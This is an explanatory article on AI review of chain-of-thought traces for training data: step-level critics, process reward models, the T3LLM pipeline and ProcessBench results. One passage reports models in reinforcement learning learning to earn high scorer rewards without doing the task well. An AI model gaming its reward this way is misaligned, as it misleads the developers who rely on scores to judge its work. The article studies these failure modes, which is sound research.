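# AI review of chain-of-thought reasoning: how one model checks and corrects another's reasoning before it is used for training

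## What it means for one model to review another's reasoning

Chain-of-thought review prepares training text for large language models. One model solves a problem and writes out its steps. A second model reads the steps and corrects any mistakes it finds. The corrected text is then used to train a third model, or to train the first one again. Most published experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can compare the result with a known answer.

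A chain of thought, or trace, is the series of reasoning steps a model writes out in working toward an answer. Models write traces mainly because doing so improves their answers, but another model can also inspect them. The reviewer can check only the written argument, which may not match the computation that produced the answer, and it cannot determine whether the two match by reading the trace carefully.

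The worker is the model that writes the reasoning trace, the reviewer checks it, and the student learns from the result. These names come from *Chain-of-thought Reviewing and Correction for Time Series Question Answering* (Su, Tian and Song, 2025), which presents a system with all three roles. One model can fill two roles, and the student is often the worker at a later stage of training. The reviewer's main task is to find the first step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it. The steps before that one, called the prefix, can stay. Later steps may rest on the mistake, so the worker or the reviewer writes a new continuation from that point.

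### How a trace trains a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text. The developer supplies a problem x and a written solution y, and adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the solution (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable, given the problem and the tokens before it. Training minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

No term in this sum depends on whether a step is true, so a false step changes the parameters just as a true one does. This is the basic reason to have a reviewer read the traces before training.

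Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on text that another, usually stronger, model wrote. A small model can learn a large model's way of solving problems from its output, without access to its parameters.

In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying a given solution. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this is appealing because many tasks have answers that are easy to check but solution paths that are hard to demonstrate. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, an early version of the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program gave credit for a right final answer and further credit for keeping to the required format. Training then subtracted the average of the 16 rewards from each attempt's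 reward and divided the result by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and all keep to the format, a right attempt ends up with about +1.7 and a wrong one with about −0.6. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Every step in an attempt receives the attempt's score, including any bad steps on the way to a right answer.

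### Why a right answer is not enough

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, print a solution that shows what such a score can hide. The problem asks for the number of ways to choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, split the problem into cases:

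- English, Algebra and Geometry, plus one of History, Art and Latin: 3 ways.
- English, Algebra "and another math course", plus one of the same three: 3 ways.
- English, Geometry "and another math course", plus one of the same three: 3 ways.

The total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, is correct only by luck. Geometry is the only mathematics course besides Algebra, so the second and third cases count the same three combinations as the first. The trace misses the other six, which contain Algebra without Geometry or Geometry without Algebra. If Music were added to the list, the same method would give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, but the correct total would be 16.

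A program that checks only the answer passes this trace. Supervised fine-tuning would then teach a student to reproduce the double count, and reinforcement learning would reward it in full. Gemma also wrote an attempt at the same problem with the cases properly separated, but it took the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and arrived at 15. The answer check throws that one away, although its plan is sound and fixing a single number would repair it. (Chandra and colleagues did find that wrong-answer traces can make useful training text.)

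Two studies checked how often a right answer rests on bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with right answers from each of two models, and judged the reasoning wrong in four of Gemma's and in two from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Twenty traces is a very small sample, and neither model is close to today's best. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in a branch that the trace abandoned or repaired, concerned a side remark, or were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not change the requested result. So lucky answers of the double-counting sort look much rarer in strong models than the Gemma sample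 would suggest. False steps that don't affect the answer are more common, and whether a reviewer should act on them depends on whether they do any harm in training.

Rewarding answers alone can also make traces harder to check. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks. They then deleted the answer from each trace and asked a second model to predict it twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. When the two predictions agree, the trace contains enough to determine the answer. Training generally raised accuracy, but agreement fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix task, for instance, the traces shrank to high-level plans without the intermediate results a reviewer would need to check. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning on good traces before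 reinforcement learning raised agreement, which kept rising during the reinforcement learning. This is some evidence for training a model on good traces before rewarding its answers, though only from small models.

### What a second model can do with a trace

Suppose the double-counting trace goes to a second model. At minimum, that model can score the steps, giving the first case a high probability of being right and the second a low one. These scores can be used to pick the best of several traces or as a reward, but they can't correct a trace because they add no new reasoning.

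The second model can also comment that the only other mathematics course is Geometry, so this case repeats the one before. The worker then has to act on the comment, and may not. More directly, the second model can replace the step, striking out the second case and writing "English and Algebra without Geometry: choose two of History, Art and Latin, 3 ways". One of the two models then carries on to a new total, and the trace contains a sentence that the worker did not write. Finally, the second model can rewrite the whole solution, so that all of the text is its own. Rewriting need not correct anything. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma paraphrase correct human-written solutions to bring their wording closer to what a model would write, with instructions to keep them correct.

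When the review happens matters as much as its form. Before training, the reviewer can see a reference solution (a known answer or a worked solution), make many attempts, and discard those that fail. The developer pays for this review once, and the student model then answers without a reviewer. When the review happens while a user waits, the reviewer has no known answer to check against, each review adds delay and cost to that reply, and a bad correction goes straight to the user. Some systems review at both points, so the two can be compared.

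### From human labels to model-written critiques

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the best-known early test of checking reasoning steps, used people as the reviewers. OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the supervision stopped at the first wrong step. OpenAI calls this process supervision, in contrast to outcome supervision, which uses only the final result. OpenAI used the labels to train a scoring model that estimates the probability that each step is right. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60.

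For the main test, a solver based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each method had to pick one solution per problem. The scorer trained on step labels picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison less reliable. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large scorer in place of human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found little difference in final performance between the two methods on grade-school problems.

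OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), presented the result as good for safety too, since rewarding each step trains a model to follow reasoning that people have endorsed. The experiment trained the scorer and used it to choose among finished solutions, but it did not train the solver on the scores, so it did not test this benefit.

Human labels were the expensive part, and Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate them, but others soon found several. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that has a model continue from a given step several times and rates the step by how many continuations reach the known answer. A later method, OmegaPRM, scaled this up with tree search. These labels require an answer key but no human labellers. They are noisy, because a continuation can recover from a bad step or go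 wrong after a good one. They are also only numbers, with no explanation of what is wrong.

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo check solutions step by step, identify the first wrong step and write a new solution from there. If the original answer was wrong, they kept the critique and the correction only when the new solution reached the known answer. If the original answer was right, they kept the critique only when it found no fault. Otherwise GPT-4-Turbo tried again, typically up to 16 times. For MATH, the first round of solutions came from OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. For wrong solutions, GPT-4-Turbo also saw a reference solution, and a second pass removed phrases such as "According to the reference".

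Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, improved from 50.4% to 57.6% on 500 MATH problems after fine-tuning on this material and on critiques it wrote of its own solutions. Those scores are for answers given without self-review. Letting the model review and correct its work before replying added only 0.2 points. Training on the corrections without the critiques gave 55.4%, and training on the critiques without the corrections gave 52.8%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the corrected solutions.

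The filter is reliable only if every step leading to a correct answer is also correct, and the double-counting trace is a counterexample. If a reviewer correctly objected to that trace, the procedure would discard its critique and keep sampling until a critique approved every step. Human labels were a check independent of the answer. Judging critiques by the answer removes that check, so flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer again goes undetected.

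In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a separate model as the reviewer. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 76,321 critiques from GPT-4o, most of which addressed deliberately flawed solutions. For each critique, they had a worker model revise its solution ten times, and they kept the critique if more than 30% of the revisions reached the right answer.

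The reviewer then joined a self-training loop, in which a worker learns from its own successes. In each of three rounds the worker wrote several solutions per problem. Right answers went directly into the training set, while the reviewer commented on the wrong ones and the worker revised them. Revisions that reached the right answer joined the set as well. Without a reviewer, such a loop collects plenty of solutions to easy problems and very few to hard ones, and the imbalance grows from round to round. Comments on failed attempts bring in more solutions to the hard problems. On the MATH test problems, Xi and colleagues measured these accuracies:

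| Training of the worker | Answers alone | Reviewer also comments before the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-training without a reviewer | 20.2% | 27.0% |
| Self-training with a reviewer | 31.3% | 31.4% |

Using the reviewer at answer time raised the score by about 7 points for a worker trained without it, but by almost nothing for a worker trained with it. Xi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the second worker had absorbed the reviewer's help, but it could also mean that this reviewer cannot fix the remaining errors. The gain from 20.2% to 31.3% is large, but the reviewer's comments may not account for all of it, because the loop with the reviewer also makes extra attempts at the problems the worker failed. And since right answers skip review, a solution that counts something twice but still reaches the right answer would enter the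 training set unreviewed.

Scoring steps during reinforcement learning led to a different problem. DeepSeek chose not to use learned scorers for reasoning tasks after observing that models in large-scale training learn to earn high scores without doing the task well. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer checks as reliable but uninformative about individual steps, and step scores as informative but produced by a model that can be biased or exploited. Correcting text before training carries less of this risk, because the worker is not trained to raise the reviewer's scores.

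Some more recent step checkers learn from formal verification tools instead of from people or the final answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to such checkers, and *LeanPRM* applies the idea to proofs in ordinary language, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every inference. A formal check would reject the second case of the counting problem regardless of the total, provided the case had first been translated correctly into Lean.

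## One complete pipeline, from first draft to trained student

T3LLM, the source of the names worker, reviewer and student, answers questions about time series, which are lists of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or hourly temperatures. Su and colleagues chose this subject partly because a reviewer can compare a trace with the data. If a worker writes that sales rose in March, the reviewer can check the sales figures.

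The questions come from two existing datasets, CTQA and TMQA. CTQA has multiple-choice questions about trends, volatility, seasonal patterns and outliers. TMQA has multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended questions. The open-ended ones ask a model to classify a series, detect an anomaly, forecast the next values or fill in missing ones (imputation). Together the datasets have about 124,000 training questions and 66,000 test questions.

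In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 is both worker and reviewer, and it has access to the reference answer when it checks its own work. The student is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

### What each model receives

The worker receives the question, the series and a working prompt with instructions to write numbered steps in one block and only the answer in another. The steps must be based on the numbers and the definitions in the question, not on outside knowledge.

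The reviewer receives the question, the series, the worker's trace and answer, and the reference answer. It is prompted to read the steps in order and find the first wrong one. A step counts as wrong if it misdescribes the numbers, misapplies a definition, or supports a conclusion that contradicts the correct answer. The last criterion causes problems in forecasting because the data can be used to check what a trace claims about the past, but not what it should have predicted. Suppose sales grew steadily for twelve months and then fell in the thirteenth. A worker that predicts further growth has reasoned sensibly, but a reviewer that knows the outcome can mark the step as wrong.

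When the reviewer finds a wrong step, it follows these instructions:

- Copy the earlier steps unchanged.
- Copy the wrong step as well.
- Add a line headed "Reflection" that explains the mistake and describes a better direction in abstract terms.
- Delete all later steps and the answer.

If the reviewer finds no error and the answer matches the reference, it returns a fixed marker and leaves the trace unchanged. The prompt has no instruction for a trace that looks sound but ends in a wrong answer, which may lead the reviewer to mark a correct step as wrong. The prompt does cover flawed traces with right answers, which the self-training loop of Xi and colleagues accepted without review. A T3LLM reviewer could therefore flag the double-counted course choices if it detected the error.

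The worker then receives the question and the edited trace, but not the reference answer. A continuing prompt tells it to copy the existing text exactly, treat it as fixed, and add new steps consistent with the latest reflection. The reviewer reads the result, and the cycle repeats for up to three rounds.

### One round on a small example

Take an invented question. Monthly sales are 12, 15, 14, 30 and 16. By how much does the peak exceed the mean of the other months? The worker writes:

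1. The peak is 30, in the fourth month.
2. The other months add up to 12 + 15 + 14 + 16 = 57.
3. Their mean is 57 / 5 = 11.4.
4. The difference is 30 − 11.4 = 18.6.

The reviewer sees these steps, the answer 18.6 and the reference answer 15.75. Steps 1 and 2 agree with the data. Step 3 divides the sum of four months by five, the number of months in the whole series. Step 4 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong mean, so the reviewer deletes it. Its comment on step 3 might read, "The sum leaves out the peak month, so the divisor must leave it out too." This explains the error without giving the correct mean, 14.25, or the reference answer, 15.75.

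The worker continues from the comment. Four months remain, so their mean is 57 / 4 = 14.25, and the difference is 30 − 14.25 = 15.75. In the next round, the reviewer finds no error in the new steps and the answer matches, so the loop ends.

Where the trace is cut matters because the worker is not allowed to change the steps before the cut. If the reviewer had marked step 4 as the error, the worker would have had to keep the mean of 11.4. It could then have contradicted its own trace or reached another wrong answer, and the error would not have been fixed until the next round.

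### Keeping the answer out of the comment

If the comment revealed the answer, 15.75, the worker could put that number at the end of any argument, and the student would learn from steps that don't support their conclusion. The reviewing prompt therefore forbids the reviewer from stating or hinting at the correct label, option or values.

The reviewer cannot avoid leaking the answer in some cases. On a true-or-false question, saying that the trace reaches the wrong conclusion reveals the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, only one is left after three have been rejected. Even asking the worker to continue is a clue, since the reviewer will mostly do so when the answer is wrong. Su and colleagues do not report how often the comments revealed the answer, or how often the worker changed its answer without fixing its reasoning.

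*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) shows how much a known answer can contribute to such a loop. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised their own answers, and the experimenters stopped them once an answer was correct, so revision could not lower accuracy. When the models had to decide for themselves when to stop, accuracy fell on every benchmark. Using a reference answer is legitimate when preparing training text, because the student won't have it at test time. But a high success rate in the loop would be weak evidence that the reviewer judges reasoning well.

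### From several versions to one training text

Each question can produce several versions of a trace, and T3LLM keeps the best one for training. For questions with a definite answer, the best version is one that gets it right. For forecasting and imputation, it is the one whose numbers are closest to the reference. Because T3LLM only ranks the versions, the least wrong one can still go to the student when all of them are wrong. Su and colleagues do not report how many of the training traces end in a wrong answer. The ranking is also not based on the reasoning steps, so a lucky forecast ranks above a careful one that is further from the reference.

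The student then learns to write the trace and the answer. Its training loss is L = L_cot + L_ans, where L_cot covers the trace tokens and L_ans covers the answer tokens. If both parts are sums over tokens, they add up to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If each part is an average over its own tokens, a 4-token answer counts as much as a 400-token trace, so each answer token has a hundred times the weight of a trace token. Su and colleagues specify cross-entropy for both parts, but don't say whether they sum or average it over tokens.

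### Removing the wrong step or keeping it

The main text of the T3LLM paper and its appendix disagree about what the student reads. According to the main text, the reviewer removes the wrong step and everything after it, then appends its comment to the correct steps that remain. In the prompt, the reviewer copies the wrong step and puts the comment after it. For the sales question, the two procedures give these training texts:

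| Part of the trace | Main text | Prompt in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Peak is 30; other months add up to 57 | kept | kept |
| 57 / 5 = 11.4 | removed | kept |
| Comment on the divisor | follows the sum of 57 | follows the wrong mean |
| 57 / 4 = 14.25; 30 − 14.25 = 15.75 | added | added |

With the wrong step removed, the student learns to go from the sum to the correct mean. But the comment still refers to an incorrect division that is no longer in the trace. Unless someone deletes or rewords the comment, the student also learns to interrupt correct reasoning to object to mistakes that aren't there.

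Keeping the wrong step lets the comment make sense and shows the student how to notice a mistake and recover. But fine-tuning on that step also makes the student more likely to write "57 / 5 = 11.4". A developer can avoid this by leaving the wrong step in the text and excluding its tokens from the loss. Su and colleagues don't mention such masking. The continuing prompt requires the worker to copy everything, so a trace that needs three corrections would contain three wrong steps and three reflections.

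*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides some evidence for keeping mistakes in training traces. Tsui planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own text, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. Across 14 open models not trained for long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Common fine-tuning datasets for such models contain almost no examples of a writer catching a mistake, and fine-tuning on 5,306 traces with an error followed by a correction reduced the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training. However, these results are for planted errors, and when Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the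 models as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

A second experiment is less encouraging. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, built traces much like those in the T3LLM prompt, with the model's wrong step intact, a short reflection and a corrected continuation. They compared several ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, and measured the share of competition problems it solved in one attempt:

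| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on error-and-correction traces | 30.6% | 20.2% | 12.3% |
| Outcome-reward reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| The same, with error-and-correction traces added | 46.7% | 36.5% | 20.6% |

The difference may arise because supervised fine-tuning treats every trace as equally worth copying, whereas in the reinforcement learning runs, a corrected trace that still ended in a wrong answer counted against the steps in it. Supervised fine-tuning on such corrections had helped earlier. The starting model had already been trained this way on 45,000 examples, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 23.1%, but further training on the same kind of material made it slightly worse.

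Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, found a way to show a student its mistake without training it to write the mistake. In 90% of their examples the flawed trace is part of the input, and the student learns to produce only a diagnosis, the sound prefix and a corrected continuation. In the remaining 10% it sees the question alone and learns the clean solution. (Some other methods train only on the prefix and a single replacement step, without any continuation.)

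### Results on the test questions

Su and colleagues compared the trained student with the same Qwen model under a step-by-step prompt, and with a variant of that prompt that also asks the model to reflect on its steps. They also ran three existing systems for time-series questions: ChatTS, ChatTime and Time-MQA. In the last two rows, which give the mean absolute error, lower is better:

| Task | Step-by-step prompt | Best other system | T3LLM student |
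|---|---|---|---|
| CTQA, multiple choice | 0.390 | 0.467 (ChatTS) | 0.665 |
| TMQA, multiple choice | 0.574 | 0.589 (reflection prompt) | 0.635 |
| TMQA, true or false | 0.635 | 0.637 (ChatTS) | 0.766 |
| TMQA, classification | 0.495 | 0.483 (reflection prompt) | 0.572 |
| TMQA, anomaly detection | 0.513 | 0.526 (reflection prompt) | 0.532 |
| TMQA, forecasting error | 640.2 | 628.4 (ChatTime) | 545.3 |
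| TMQA, imputation error | 72.6 | 64.9 (ChatTime) | 50.2 |

The student ranks first on every task, with large gains on CTQA and true-or-false questions but almost none in anomaly-detection accuracy. The forecasting figures are hard to interpret because Su and colleagues left each series in its original units, so a 1% error on a series in the millions outweighs any error on a series in the tens. The student's root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, is 7,586, about 14 times its mean absolute error, so a few series with very large values could decide the comparison.

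The reflection prompt scored about the same as the plain one, so asking this model to check itself did little. That gives Su and colleagues a reason to train the model to do so. But they don't describe fine-tuning the model for either prompt, while the T3LLM student learned from up to 124,000 questions of the same kinds as those in the test.

### How many rounds of review

Su and colleagues also trained students on traces from at most 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 rounds of correction. One round was enough to beat the step-by-step prompt on every TMQA task. Scores kept rising until three rounds, mainly in forecasting and imputation, then stayed level up to five and were slightly lower at ten. They attribute the drop to the long series of comments, which they say makes the model's answers overly cautious.

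Systems that review answers at the time of use, without a reference answer, show similar diminishing returns. In *ProCrit* (2026), on detecting sarcasm in posts with text and images, one round of critique and revision raised F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, from 81.1 to 83.1. F1 then stayed between 82.8 and 83.3 for four more rounds. *SEPAL* (2026) shows that gains can level off because new errors offset most of the additional corrections. The first exchange with a critic raised accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9%, 89% of the total gain. It changed 6.5% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. By the fourth round, these figures were 7.8% and 4.1%.

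The pattern is less regular with other models. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tried up to three rounds with two Qwen models. When the system accepted a revision only if it raised a quality score, extra rounds brought no further gain. When it accepted every revision, the smaller model improved through all three rounds and the larger one peaked at two.

In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) tested up to four rounds of step-by-step criticism on 11 combinations of models and test sets. The best score came after four rounds in six combinations, after three rounds in three, and after two rounds in the other two. On 30 AIME problems, a small GPT-5.4 model improved from 63.3% after one round to 90.0% after three, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super rose from 63.3% to 80.0% and then fell to 70.0%. Nemotron had scored 90.2% without any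 criticism. Chen ran each combination only once, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller changes mean little.

Right answers turning wrong should be less of a problem for T3LLM, because it can pick the best version of each trace at the end. Its small decline at ten rounds probably has another cause. Each extra round gives another chance to reach the reference answer, whether through better reasoning, elimination or luck, so more rounds could add traces with a right answer but a poor argument and many abandoned steps. Su and colleagues did not examine the traces from the ten-round run, so both this explanation and their own are guesses.

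### Weaker reviewers and weaker workers

Two further experiments on TMQA replaced DeepSeek-R1 in one role and kept it in the other. The substitutes were DeepSeek-V3, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and the plain Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table gives the trained student's accuracy:

| Substitute for R1 | As reviewer: true or false | As reviewer: multiple choice | As worker: true or false | As worker: multiple choice |
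|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.635 | 0.766 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.680 | 0.603 | 0.742 | 0.624 |
| Distilled Qwen | 0.661 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.591 |
| Plain Qwen | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.618 | 0.573 |

Accuracy on true-or-false questions drops 8.6 points when V3 replaces R1 as the reviewer, but only 2.4 when it replaces R1 as the writer of the first draft. A good reviewer can evidently make up for a somewhat weaker worker, but not for a much weaker one. With plain Qwen as the worker, accuracy falls to 0.618, while the same model reached 0.635 with only a step-by-step prompt. On 2,131 test questions that difference could be chance, and multiple choice is level at 0.573 against 0.574. But Qwen was in effect learning from its own work, corrected by a much stronger reviewer that knew every answer, and it gained nothing on these two question types.

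Su and colleagues explain that small workers often fail to write a correct trace at first, and that later correction does not keep the student from learning the wrong ones. If so, wrong traces get through the final selection, at least when the worker is weak. The experiments on student training are needed to judge how much harm they do.

The reviewer column is the best evidence that review itself matters, because R1 wrote the first drafts in all four rows. But it does not show how much review adds compared with no review. A poor reviewer can cut sound steps and add false criticism as well as miss errors, so the student that learned from plain Qwen's reviews may be worse than one that learned from R1's unreviewed drafts.

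### The missing comparison

Su and colleagues did not train a student on R1's unreviewed drafts, or on drafts filtered only by whether the answer was right. The T3LLM student differs from the prompted Qwen model in at least four ways: it was trained on the task, and its training traces came from a stronger model, were selected by their answers, and were reviewed. The 13-point gain on true-or-false questions could come from any of these. To isolate the effect of review, a developer would let R1 write up to four independent attempts per question, keep the best one by the same rule, and train an identical student on the result.

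Other work on time series suggests that the alternative explanations could account for much of the gain. In *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on plain answers, which raised its accuracy on three kinds of question from 41.0% to 78.3%. Training on R1 traces with right answers, followed by reinforcement learning, brought it to 82.9%. A second model checked the quality of the steps, but nobody cut and continued the traces. In the T3LLM experiments, however, practice alone did not help much. Time-MQA, which learns from questions and answers without this kind of trace, reached only 0.564 on true-or-false questions. This suggests that R1's reasoning contributed to the gain, but it doesn't show whether that reasoning needed review.

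For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues did run a comparison of this kind. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, either solved each problem from scratch, with new attempts until the answer was right, or corrected a student's failed attempt from its first wrong step. Both methods gave one trace per problem, for the same problems. Average accuracy over five test sets was:

| Training traces | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
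|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solutions, checked by answer | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Corrected attempts, one right-answer version at random | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Corrected attempts, the version easiest for the student | 79.0% | 80.0% |

Correction alone added 0.7 and 0.9 points, but Llama's score fell on three of the five test sets. Choosing the version whose first corrected sentences the student model assigned the highest probability added another 2.4 and 1.0 points.

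The teacher's instructions mattered more than either. In the experiments above, they depended on how the student failed. If it kept giving the same wrong answer, for instance, the teacher had to address the misconception from several angles. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these instructions with a single instruction to keep the longest correct prefix and change only the error, Llama's average dropped to 72.9%. This version, the closest to T3LLM, did worse than training on the teacher's own solutions.

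This shows that cutting at the first wrong step doesn't always beat an answer check, and that a 13-point gain from review alone would be surprising. The result may not carry over to T3LLM, where the worker, not the student, makes the mistakes and writes the continuation.

The reviewer's accuracy is the other large unknown. Su and colleagues do not report how often R1 chose the right step or how often it criticised a sound one, and they did not test a reviewer without the reference answer. A small audit would have helped, like that of Zhu and colleagues, who checked 50 corrected traces and found the cut in the right place in 44.

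## Finding the first wrong step, and what reviewers miss

An audit of 50 traces, like that of Zhu and colleagues, gives only a rough idea of how well a reviewer finds errors. Larger tests use traces in which mathematicians have marked the first wrong step, so a program can compare the reviewer's choice with theirs. The best known is *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. (The first author is not the Zheng of *Critic-CoT*.)

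### What counts as the first wrong step

In ProcessBench, the reviewer receives a problem and a trace divided into numbered steps. It must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A step can be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid inference, a misused concept, or a missing condition or justification.

The task stops at the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. In the sales example from the previous section, step 3 gets the mean wrong and step 4 subtracts that mean correctly, so careful labellers could disagree about whether to pass step 4.

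*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by labelling prefixes instead of single steps, so nobody has to decide whether step 4 of the sales trace is right in itself. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error, and 0 otherwise. The labels for the sales trace are 0, 0, 1, 1. Adding a step cannot remove an earlier error, so yₜ₊₁ is never smaller than yₜ, and the first 1 marks the first wrong step.

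The rule works less well for a trace that corrects itself. Reasoning models often write a wrong step and then replace it, but the prefix label stays at 1 from the mistake onwards. Jia and colleagues leave such traces out of their main analysis. A reviewer that cuts training text at a repaired mistake also deletes the repair. Some of the harmless false steps that Yeadon and colleagues found were mistakes that the trace later corrected.

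### How ProcessBench scores a reviewer

The 3,400 traces come from 12 open Qwen and Llama models. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked each trace, with a reference solution available. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the traces because no three of five experts agreed. Among the remaining flawed Omni-MATH traces, the first three experts agreed on only 48%. So some of the labels are probably wrong, and the traces that were hardest to judge are missing from the test.

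The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed traces in which the reviewer names exactly the first wrong step and b is the share of sound traces it passes. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, and a reviewer that passes everything scores 0. Suppose one reviewer finds the error in 10 of 100 flawed traces and passes 90 of 100 sound ones, while another does each for 50 of 100. Both average 50%, but the first scores 18% and the second 50%.

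Real reviewers fail in both directions, as these results on the MATH traces show:

| Reviewer | First wrong step found | Sound traces passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.4% | 98.3% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9% | 2.7% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 93.1% | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4% | 76.6% | 63.6 |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 95.1% | 88.9 |

The first model passes almost every trace, while the second flags nearly all of them. The two in the middle have similar scores, but GPT-4o wrongly flags 23% of sound traces and Qwen2.5-72B flags 7%. A developer who plans to rewrite every flagged trace should check both columns before choosing between these two.

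The score for flawed traces also counts two kinds of failure alike. A reviewer can pass the trace as sound, or it can notice a problem but name a step before or after the first wrong one.

By the same labels, the share of right-answer traces that contain a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The traces came from open models from 2024, which were working near the limit of their ability on the harder sets. The share was 16% in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, which came from much stronger models.

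### Prompted reviewers and trained scorers

The simplest reviewer is a general model prompted to check the trace step by step. In one ProcessBench problem, the task is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The trace correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, tested the identity at 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and identified that step as the error. Models trained to reason at length before answering did best overall. Across ProcessBench's four sets, o1-mini averaged 87.9 and QwQ 71.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

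A developer can also train a scorer like OpenAI's, often called a process reward model. It reads the trace once, and the first step whose probability falls below a threshold counts as the error. This is much cheaper per trace than a written critique, but the result depends heavily on where the training labels come from. Zheng and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both worked with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so their results can be set side by side:

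| How the model became a reviewer | Average ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.9 |
| Training on labels from sampled continuations | 27.8 |
| Training on final answers alone | 40.2 |
| Training on OpenAI's human step labels | 56.5 |

The scorers in the second and third rows were trained on the same traces, but the scorer in the last row was trained on different traces, so the labels may not fully explain its lead.

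Labels from continuations do poorly because they measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. This makes Math-Shepherd's labels noisy. The labels also change with the model that writes the continuations. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar weakness: a scorer trained on pseudo-labels, which an automatic procedure assigns without anyone checking the steps, did very badly on ProcessBench. The best result in that comparison came from a Qwen scorer trained with large-scale step supervision.

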